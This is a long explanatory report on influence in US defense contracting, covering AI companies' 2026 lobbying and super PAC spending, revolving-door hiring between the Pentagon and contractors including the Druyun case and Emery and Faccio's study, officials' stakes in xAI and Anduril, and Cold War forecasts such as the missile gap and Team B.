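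Donations seem to have little effect on how members of Congress vote. Richard Fleisher found in 1985 that a House member's ideology predicted votes on defense much better than money from contractors' PACs did. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about forty studies of donations and votes on all subjects. In roughly three out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes away from what the donors wanted. Companies mostly give to politicians who already agree with them.

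If a dollar of donations brought in $410 of contracts, companies should give far more than they do. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculated in *The Politics of Contracting* that large contractors had spent 8 cents on lobbying and donations for every $100 of federal contracts since 1997. Perhaps the money buys little, or perhaps much of the influence does not appear in the records. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) suggests the second explanation, because some contributions are hidden or do not take the form of money.

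Floor votes may also reveal little about influence, because they are public and most concern whole budgets. A change to one contract's price or deadline attracts almost no attention, and the studies of contracts find the strongest signs of influence in such changes. On this evidence, connections probably help companies get better terms, particularly when decisions get little attention, but they do not reliably rescue bad products or determine how much the country spends on defense.

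### What AI companies spend on lobbying

AI companies' spending on lobbying is growing quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Quartz (2026) reported that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

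| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

Established companies still spend much more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI together had spent in six months. Stockton, writing for More Perfect Union, reports that Lockheed Martin spent over $15 million in 2025, partly to lobby on rules for buying weapons. That is about five times Anthropic's total for the year.

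The subjects of the lobbying differ as well. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, in the second quarter of 2026. These issues mostly concern rules for the industry rather than orders for its products, so a study that matched AI companies' lobbying to their defense contracts would miss most of what they lobbied for.

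Such a study would also mislead. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in both quarters in the table, and in those months the Pentagon banned Anthropic and signed a classified deal with OpenAI. This does not show that lobbying loses contracts, because a company in trouble with the government hires more lobbyists. However, Anthropic's spending had been rising in almost every quarter since 2023, well before the dispute.

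Lobbying filings are also incomplete, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count communications that a federal contract requires. In their 2025 agreements, AI companies promised the Pentagon briefings and advice that may influence policy more than anything a registered lobbyist does, and the companies do not have to disclose them in lobbying reports.

AI companies have also made very low opening offers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. Software companies often use such discounts to win customers, and these offers needed no political connections. But the government's eventual cost will depend on the renewal price, as it depended on the later increase in the example above. Competition between suppliers should hold that price down as long as agencies can switch easily.

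### Election spending in 2026

The AI industry's largest political spending went to elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 midterms (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy group $40 million, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations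 in Congress* (Earle 2026). That is more than ten times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year.

The networks fought hardest over the House seat for New York's 12th District, where Democrats held their primary in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan reported that Public First spent about $15 million to support him and that Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent over $8.1 million to defeat him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network did not get an opponent of regulation.

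Leading the Future did badly in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans that either network supported lost. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, and it finished with just over $20 million.

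Its record had looked excellent before November. By CNBC's count during the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won, one had lost, and two were still waiting for their elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains why such figures mean little, using the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which follow a similar strategy. They claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but they had won all 74 races in which their candidate was already the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donating to likely winners makes donations look influential, which is one reason that studies of contracts need close elections or sudden deaths to establish cause.

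The losses don't show that the money was useless, either. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and Republicans backed by AI money lost along with many others. A few million dollars in one race could not have offset a national swing of that size. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote.

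Super PACs can also influence politicians without changing an election result. White argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them. A member who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising may drop a bill that nobody outside the committee has heard of, and that decision would not appear in lobbying reports or election results. If White is right, the November defeats may weaken the industry in Congress more by reducing that fear than through the lost seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, mainly because Democrats had won and not because AI had decided many votes.

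## What happens when officials and contractors trade jobs?

Companies also gain influence by hiring the people who used to buy from them. Fifty-two large defense contractors employed 2,435 people in 2006 who had recently been generals, admirals, senior executives, program managers or contracting officers at the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008). Seven of the companies employed about two thirds of them. GAO estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts that their former office or command was responsible for, and at least nine on contracts they had personally overseen.

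GAO was not looking for violations, and it noted that there might be a good reason for each of these assignments. Former officials may legally work on their old agency's contracts once a cooling-off period ends, or sooner if they do not represent the company to their former colleagues.

Even counting these employees was hard. The contractors reported only 1,263, about half the number GAO found by matching Pentagon personnel records with tax data. In a similar count, GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found 1,718 at 14 contractors in 2019. The two totals aren't comparable because the second covers far fewer companies. The 1,718 were less than 2 percent of the senior and acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since 2014.

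POGO's *Brass Parachutes* found 645 instances in 2018 in which one of the 20 largest contractors employed a former senior official, officer, member of Congress or senior congressional staffer. Nearly 90 percent of these instances involved registered lobbyists, some of whom were counted several times because they worked for several contractors. POGO, which wants tighter rules, says the vast majority of the people it identified broke no law.

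### The Druyun case

Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's top career procurement officer until she retired in 2002. In 2000 Boeing hired her daughter and future son-in-law at her request, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). Two years later Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, recruited Druyun while she was still responsible for dozens of the company's contracts. Sears knew the talks created a conflict of interest but continued them, according to case documents that the Department of Defense (2004) released.

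The largest deal Druyun handled was a $23 billion plan for the Air Force to lease 100 refueling tankers from Boeing. She agreed to a higher price than she thought was right, partly as a "parting gift to Boeing", according to court records cited in Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) reported that she also gave Boeing a European competitor's confidential prices. The Congressional Budget Office found that the deal would have overcharged taxpayers by nearly $5.7 billion. Boeing gave Druyun a salary of $250,000 and a $50,000 signing bonus, more than double her Air Force pay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2004). The overcharge would have been about 19,000 times her first-year salary and bonus.

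Prosecutors had evidence of Druyun's job talks with Boeing well before they had evidence that she had favored the company. In April 2004 she pleaded guilty to negotiating for a job with Boeing, whose contracts she handled, but denied that this had affected her decisions. She had also altered a notebook to support her story. In July she failed a polygraph test and then admitted favoring Boeing in four negotiations. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004) reports that a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. Without her confession, the public record would have shown a conflict of interest but no proof of a quid pro quo.

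The tanker lease fell through, and in 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and a separate one about a competitor's rocket launch documents. POGO considers the outcome unusual. In another case, the Pentagon's inspector general found that an official had hidden job talks with Amazon and made false statements about them, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

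### Evidence from 420,153 careers

We can't know from one confession how often companies use jobs as rewards. In *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio looked for a pattern in the careers of 420,153 directors, executives and other senior people at 12,869 companies from 2000 to 2018, and in those companies' contracts with 187 federal agencies. The study covers the whole executive branch, but the Defense Department was the largest source of recent officials, and the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded the most contract money.

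In an average year, 52 percent of the companies had a former official in a senior position. About 18 percent had one who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. These recent officials typically went about five weeks between jobs.

The study relies on timing. If a job is a reward for past favors, the company should win more contracts before it hires the official. If the company wants the official's knowledge, the gains should come afterward. Emery and Faccio compared each company's contracts with the official's old agency to their level at least three years before the hire. They also adjusted for how the company was doing that year across all agencies and how much the agency was buying from the company's industry. This rules out a war that raises everyone's orders, or a company's general growth, as the explanation for the results. It doesn't rule out a change specific to one company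 and one agency, such as a new product the agency wants.

On average, a given company and agency had a 2.75 percent chance of signing a contract in a given year. The table shows how that chance changed around a hire, in percentage points.

| Time relative to the hire | Hired within two years of leaving the agency | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Year before | +2.1 | +0.3 |
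| Year of the hire | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Year after | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Two years after | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Three or more years after | +2.0 | −0.8 |

After a company hired a recent official, its chance of getting a contract from the official's old agency rose by 74 to 87 percent of the average chance, making it almost twice as likely to get one. These increases are statistically significant. Officials who joined later had typically been out of the agency for 14 years, and hiring them brought no increase. That makes it unlikely that companies were benefiting from the general talent or prestige of former officials. The benefit seems to come from fresh knowledge of an agency or fresh contacts inside it.

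The increase of 2.1 points in the year before the hire is also significant, and it resembles the Druyun case. But Emery and Faccio give several reasons to doubt that officials were steering contracts to their future employers. When they compared hiring companies with similar companies in the same industry that had hired no recent official, the increase before the hire shrank and was no longer significant, while the increases after it remained. They also looked at presidential appointees who moved to companies in the year after a presidential election, who had both the power to do favors and a strong reason to want a new job. Their future employers had not been winning more contracts. A company might also hire an official to help manage a contract it has just won. Emery and Faccio conclude that expertise is the main reason for these hires, without ruling out bribery in individual cases.

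The conclusion is reasonable, but the tests would miss some of the behavior that critics worry about. Druyun was a career official, so a test of presidential appointees would have left her out. The study would also miss officials who go easy on a whole industry in the hope that some company in it will hire them. POGO quotes an internal Air Force memo from 1983 on what happens to a colonel or general who complains about high costs and poor quality: "no nice man will come to see him when he retires". If many officers heed that warning, every contractor benefits, and the study's adjustment for each agency's purchases from each industry removes the effect from the results.

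The study also cannot separate technical skill from personal connections, since "knowledge" here covers both. Research on lobbyists suggests that connections are worth a lot. POGO cites a 2010 London School of Economics study that found lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, even though their expertise had not changed.

Studies of single agencies differ on whether companies reward leniency. As Emery and Faccio recount, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners were more likely to get jobs at companies to which they had granted more patents. But several studies of financial regulators found that aggressive enforcement helped regulators' later careers, perhaps because it showed that they were good at their work. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that officials who later went into industry had issued fewer and less costly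 rules than those who stayed. Procurement officers may be closer to patent examiners, because both make decisions worth money to one identifiable company.

### Why the public still pays

Taxpayers might benefit if companies hired former officials only for their competence, because a company that understands what an agency needs should waste less time. Emery and Faccio tested this by looking at contract renegotiations, and the results were bad for the government. Companies that had a recent official in a senior post when they signed a contract were more than twice as likely to get a price increase later, and the increases were 24 percent larger.

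Companies without a recent official got a price increase on 0.86 percent of their contracts, and the increase averaged 188 percent of the original price. Companies with a recent official got one on 2.10 percent of their contracts, and it averaged 238 percent. The expected increase on a $10 million contract is therefore about $162,000 without a recent official and about $500,000 with one, a difference of 3.38 percent of the contract's value. Emery and Faccio applied that percentage to the $813 billion in contracts that companies with recent officials signed from 2000 to 2018, and estimated that the government paid an extra $27.5 billion.

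The authors found the effect in fixed-price contracts, which are for simpler jobs that a company should be able to price correctly at the start. They found no significant effect in contracts that pay the seller's costs plus a fee, which agencies use for complex work. This pattern doesn't fit the innocent explanation that companies hire former officials when their projects are getting harder, and that hard projects tend to need changes. If that were the cause, the effect should be strongest in the contracts used for complex work.

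Companies that hire former officials may benefit in the same way that Brogaard and colleagues found politically connected companies did, by bidding low and then renegotiating. Emery and Faccio suggest that someone who knows an agency's procedures and decision makers would be extremely valuable for this strategy. It can work without anyone breaking the law, since the former official may simply know which office approves changes and what paperwork it accepts.

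The $27.5 billion is a rough figure. It relies on an average increase that gives every contract equal weight, and most federal contracts are small. The Defense Logistics Agency alone signed eight million, worth about $20,000 each on average. The price of a small order can triple much more easily than the price of a billion-dollar program, so the true cost could be well below the estimate. The authors also call their findings descriptive, meaning that they do not prove the hires caused the increases. The evidence that companies with recent officials renegotiate more often is stronger than the evidence on the total cost.

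### From industry into government

When people move from industry into government, they may have to make decisions about a former employer. President Barack Obama barred lobbyists from joining agencies they had lobbied in the previous two years, but soon granted a waiver to William Lynn, a Raytheon lobbyist who became deputy defense secretary. President Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, had been on the board of General Dynamics, and Mattis's deputy, Patrick Shanahan, came from Boeing. Senator Jack Reed warned at the time that drawing leaders from one sector could lead to "group-think". Such shared beliefs can favor an industry even when officials treat all the companies in it fairly.

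Evidence on how often officials who came from industry favor their old industry is scarce and inconsistent. Gormley found in 1979 that the Federal Communications Commission was more likely to side with broadcasters when its members had come from broadcasting. Cohen extended the analysis in 1986 and found that members' industry backgrounds did not explain their votes.

An official who owns a company's shares has a clearer conflict, because the official makes money if the company does well. Michael Obadal was a senior director from January 2023 at Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, according to ProPublica's *Michael Obadal*. The Intercept (2025) reported that when President Trump nominated him as under secretary of the Army, Obadal said he would keep his Anduril stock, worth between $250,000 and $500,000. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called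 this a "textbook conflict of interest".

Obadal got the job. *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he also bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of stock in SpaceX, which owns xAI, on the day SpaceX went public. An Army spokesman replied that he had used an ordinary brokerage account, as anyone could. SpaceX has no contracts with the Army, although it does billions of dollars of business with the rest of the department. The sum is small, and the Anduril holding is a much more serious problem because the Army is an obvious customer for Anduril's weapons.

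### Moves between government and AI companies

OpenAI has hired at least two very senior people from the military establishment. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. On November 2, 2026, it announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization, two months after he resigned as Army secretary. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Driscoll will advise OpenAI's partners in government and business on using AI for national security.

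As Army secretary, Driscoll pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of having its own built, a policy that helps companies like OpenAI. Many people in government held the same view, and nobody has reported that he favored OpenAI, so this does not suggest a quid pro quo. He also left after clashing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so his contacts at the top may be less useful than his title implies. But he fits the group for which Emery and Faccio found the largest gains, and he knows how the Army decides what software to buy.

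AI companies may want former officials for help with regulation as well as contracts. Emery and Faccio also found that companies hired more people from an agency after it tightened the rules for their industry. OpenAI has more at stake in federal rules than in its Pentagon agreement, and may hire former officials for the same reason.

The most troubling AI case involves Emil Michael, the Pentagon research chief who took part in the dispute with Anthropic. Before the Senate confirmed him, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned him about his ties to technology companies that might seek defense contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses Defense Research & Engineering Nominee to Address Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). He took office in May 2025 owning a $1 million stake in xAI. In July the Pentagon signed its agreements with xAI and three competitors.

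On December 18 Michael obtained a certificate of divestiture, which lets officials postpone tax on assets they sell to avoid a conflict. Four days later the Pentagon announced plans to add xAI's Grok models to GenAI.mil, Sludge (2026) reported. Financial records made public in 2026 put Michael's gain on the shares at up to $24 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. The Pentagon says he followed the rules.

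No public evidence shows that Michael steered the July agreement to xAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received agreements with the same ceiling, and a $200 million agreement probably explains little of the rise in xAI's value. But an official has to get the certificate before selling, so Michael still owned the shares in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, an xAI competitor, to loosen its terms. That conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. Ma (2026) reported Michael's account that the break with Anthropic began when he was shocked to realize how much the department relied on its models. That may well be true, and a department that depends on one supplier has good reason to worry. But excluding Anthropic was bound to help its competitors, and outsiders cannot know whether this affected Michael's judgment. He could have avoided the question by selling the shares when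 he took office.

Michael's influence over the industry has since grown. As a member of Trump's AI task force, he has threatened AI companies with export controls if they do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Others in government have had a financial interest in xAI too. Elon Musk owned the company while he led the administration's cost-cutting effort in 2025. In *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a hostile account of his 130 days in the job, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office lists dozens of actions it considers questionable but concedes that not all of them broke the law. Sludge reported that the husband of Representative Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of xAI stock a week before the Grok announcement.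 McClain disclosed the purchase in January 2026, and there is no public evidence that she knew about the Pentagon's plans.

### The case for hiring from the other side

Governments and their suppliers both need people who know how the other side works. GAO reported in 2008 and again in 2021 that contractors gain staff who understand how the Pentagon buys, and that the Pentagon finds it easier to communicate with them. Shive and Forster found a benefit for the public in banking, where companies became less risky after hiring a former regulator, partly because they put more work into managing risk. An AI company could benefit in a similar way from hiring someone who has run a military command and knows which model errors could get people killed.

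The government probably has more need to hire from industry in AI than in defense, because it relies on AI companies to tell it what their models can do. Most people who could check those claims work or have worked at a handful of AI companies. A government that refused to hire them would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would rely even more on the companies' briefings.

Expertise is a good reason to hire people from AI companies, but not to let them keep their shares. An official who sells them on taking office loses none of that expertise. Other ties are harder to cut, including friendships, a shared outlook and the hope of going back.

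Hiring in the other direction is harder to defend on these grounds. Some retired officers have used their skills without creating a conflict of interest. Lieutenant General Thomas Bostick, who had led the Army Corps of Engineers, joined a biotechnology company and told POGO that he had promised himself never to do business with the Corps. But the gains that Emery and Faccio measured came from recent knowledge of a particular agency, which a promise like his keeps a company from using. Some of that knowledge helps a company build what the agency needs, but the public gains nothing from knowledge that gets the company a price increase on a simple fixed-price contract.

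## Did weapons makers help inflate Cold War threats?

Lobbyists and well-connected recruits can help a company win a larger share of the military budget, but the size of that budget depends largely on how dangerous the enemy looks. During the Cold War, the US government judged that danger using secret estimates of Soviet forces, and weapons makers stood to gain when those estimates were high.

A forecast that proves too high may be an honest mistake based on thin evidence rather than threat inflation. A fair test therefore compares the forecast with the evidence available at the time as well as with the later facts.

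The table shows how some famous forecasts turned out. They come from the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, and Team B, a group of outside experts who challenged the official estimates in 1976. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. The bomber numbers and the ICBM numbers for 1961 are from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, and those for 1963 are from a CIA history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

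| Soviet weapon | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (official estimates, 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 | Up to 500 (official estimate, 1957) | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1963 | 640 (Air Force, 1960) | 91 |
| Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 (Team B, 1976) | Fewer than 500 |

### The bomber gap

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés at a Soviet air display watched 28 Bisons fly past, a new type of bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence guessed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, analysts then worked out the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that it would speed up as American aircraft plants did, and that the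 Soviets would soon open a second one. They also assumed that the Soviets wanted to hit a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. By Kaplan's account, the official forecast in 1956 was 500 bombers within four or five years, somewhat lower than Garthoff's figure.

The evidence for the forecast of Soviet bomber production was thin, but the forecast was not absurd. A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor then found better evidence. The military services were responsible for studying Soviet forces, but Proctor's group was estimating Soviet spending on those forces and used that work to justify getting the bomber data. In photographs of Bison bombers, the economists found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed,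 so its output was about half the forecast.

The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Its funding was at stake as well as its reputation, because a large Soviet bomber force guaranteed support for a large American one and for a bigger share of the budget than the Army and Navy got. Army intelligence sided with the CIA. The forecast started as a reasonable guess, but it looks like inflation from the point when the Air Force defended it against the evidence of the tail numbers. Aircraft companies appear in this part of Kaplan's account only as the source of the formula for how factories speed up production.

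### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in its forecasts and kept the figure of 500. In December the intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961.

American analysts estimating the Soviet ICBM force had little to go on beyond a few test flights. American intelligence had missed nearly every important Soviet missile advance until then, as David (2020) recounts in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, so analysts had good reason to fear missing another. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him. Howard Stoertz, who wrote the CIA's *History of the 'Missile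 Gap'* (1970), concluded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. He said the agencies would have preferred not to give numbers, but defense planners needed them. Stoertz had worked on the estimates himself, so he was not a neutral judge.

By August 1960 the agencies no longer agreed on how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. For the middle of 1963 the Army and Navy forecast 200, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. Each service's forecast suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's main reason for wanting thousands of its own, and the Army and Navy could expect more money if the Soviet force was small. But even the Army and Navy forecast more than twice the actual number, although a low forecast would have helped their budgets. Budgets can explain why the services disagreed, but the lack of evidence better explains why all the forecasts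 were too high.

The Air Force had the weakest case. Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took this as a sign of technical trouble, and Garthoff writes that they were right. The Air Force took it as a sign that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, gave briefings on ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, so a failure to find missiles could no longer lower their forecast.

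### A Convair executive at the CIA

Convair built the Atlas, the first American ICBM, and stood to profit if the United States bought more missiles. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a war hero and Air Force Reserve colonel, was assistant to Convair's president. He had been an aide to Stuart Symington when Symington was Secretary of the Air Force, and by then Symington was a Democratic senator from Missouri who hoped to run for president in 1960. Lanphier told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, and on August 6 the two men went to see Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence.

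The CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests, but *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* cites one source who counted about 80 long-range tests since the start of 1957 and another who counted about 55. When Dulles asked where the figures came from, his visitors answered, "your own and other elements of the national intelligence system". Dulles had Air Force Colonel Earl McFarland check the claim with analysts from several agencies. They found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs.

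Lanphier had therefore claimed about ten times what the evidence supported. But the numbers seem to have started inside the Air Force, not at Convair. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the notes of his August 29 meeting with Symington, records that Eisenhower had heard that working-level intelligence officers gave Lanphier the numbers. The notes also identify Lanphier as a Convair executive, so the president knew the company had a stake.

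Convair's knowledge of building missiles was more useful than its executive's warning. Symington's letter contained a good argument, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. The United States planned about 100 test firings of the Atlas by the time 64 were ready for use, so the Soviets could hardly get from six tests to 500 working missiles in two or three years. Symington concluded that they must have run more tests, but it was at least as likely that they would have fewer missiles, as Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded over the following months.

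Eisenhower was not persuaded either. He reminded Symington of the bomber forecast, which had led to mistakes in American programs, and warned against buying weapons before their developers had fixed the faults. He did not mention the secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, which gave him better information than Symington had.

Some contractors pushed the estimates down. The panel of missile experts that advised Allen Dulles in August 1959 included men from Hughes Aircraft and Sylvania. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests since its previous meeting but learned of only 15. In a report enclosed in a *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*, it judged that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace rather than as a crash effort. The panel still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, which was far too many. But its members undercut the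 most alarming forecasts, even though those forecasts could have benefited some of their companies.

Politicians did more than contractors to make the missile gap famous. In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a hearing at which senators and their lawyer pressed Dulles to explain why the CIA had changed its method of estimating. Most Democrats in the Senate had heard only the Air Force's numbers and did not know about the U-2, so many probably believed the gap was real. John Kennedy, one of the critics, won the presidency that November and was still asking his staff in 1963 how the error had happened.

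On this evidence, weapons makers helped spread the idea of a missile gap but did not create it. The agencies forecast 500 Soviet missiles eight months before Lanphier went to see Dulles. Their forecast was far off because they knew so little, and the Air Force, which had the most to gain, gave the most exaggerated estimate and defended it the longest.

### RAND and the funding of think tanks

The RAND Corporation, a think tank sponsored by the Air Force, employed many of the country's leading nuclear strategists. Until 1958 its analysts could read the official estimates. The CIA then stopped giving them to contractors, including RAND, just before the forecasts began to fall. After that, Kaplan writes, RAND got its estimates from the Air Force, and almost none of its analysts knew that other agencies disagreed. To be careful, they checked whether their conclusions held if the Soviets attacked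 with only 150 or 250 missiles, but the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have only 50 by mid-1961.

In January 1959, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a surprise attack might destroy so many American bombers that the United States could not strike back effectively. He wrote that comparing the two sides' missile totals missed the point, which was how many American weapons would survive. His reasoning was sound, but the danger was not urgent because the Soviets did not have enough missiles to carry out such an attack.

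RAND sometimes disagreed with its sponsor, the Air Force. For example, it urged the Air Force to put its bombers in underground shelters, which the Air Force resisted because it preferred to spend money on offense. But the Air Force controlled the numbers that RAND's analysts started from, so it could influence their conclusions without asking for any particular result.

In this case the influence came from the military, not from weapons makers. Weapons makers do give money to Washington think tanks that write about military threats, which creates a conflict of interest. It is hard to show that the money changes analysts' conclusions, because companies may choose to fund people who already agree with them, as they do with politicians. RAND's experience suggests that readers should ask who supplied an analyst's figures as well as who paid for the work.

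### Forecasts that were too low

Wohlstetter later made the main argument against the idea that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet strength. In Foreign Policy in 1974, he compared American officials' forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had often been too low. According to Garthoff, the Soviets had 209 ICBM launchers in the mid-1960s and 1,450 by 1971. The Air Force had predicted 1,450 for 1966, a number the Soviets did reach, but later than predicted.

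Some earlier forecasts had also been too low. In the mid-1950s the agencies expected the Soviet force of medium bombers, which had a shorter range, to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they expected 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets ended up with 709.

These errors would be difficult to explain if contractors or the Air Force had controlled the estimates. Garthoff blames analysts' habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, so they forecast too many of those and too few of the weapons the Soviets wanted for use against nearby enemies. They also forecast 850 tankers to refuel Soviet bombers in midair, but the Soviet air force, which had no experience with midair refueling, acquired about 70.

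That habit may have combined with self-interest, since the Soviet weapons that analysts overestimated in the 1950s were also the best argument for new American bombers and missiles. But neither explains why forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were too low in the 1960s. Analysts may have overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap.

### Team B

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that advised the White House, also thought the estimates had been too low. It proposed letting outside experts work from the same secret data as the government's analysts. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside teams took part. The name "Team B" usually refers to the team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives*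 (1976), acknowledges that the organizers deliberately chose members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. Counting weapons cannot settle what leaders intended, but in places the team clearly went beyond its evidence. The team wrote that it was "difficult to understand" why the Soviets had not deployed a new way of detecting submarines after so much research, and suggested that they might already be operating one that nobody had noticed. The Air Force had reasoned the same way about missing launch sites. One of the experts who briefed Team B, General George Keegan, had also given some of the briefings about missiles in monasteries.

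The team also expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviets built almost 500 in total, according to The Space Review, so they cannot have had that many by then. Some intelligence projections of the period put the Soviet force at up to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Soviets were then adding about 500 warheads a year, which would have given them only about 5,000 more in a decade.

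Team B was right about some things. The agencies had recently discovered that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was twice what they had estimated. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), credited the team with some useful technical criticisms but found that its one-sided membership had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, and complained that the resulting picture of the Soviet threat was being used to justify new weapons.

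Team B's defenders had a reasonable reply. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right. Pipes defended the exercise in Commentary's *Team B*. The debate continues, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report.

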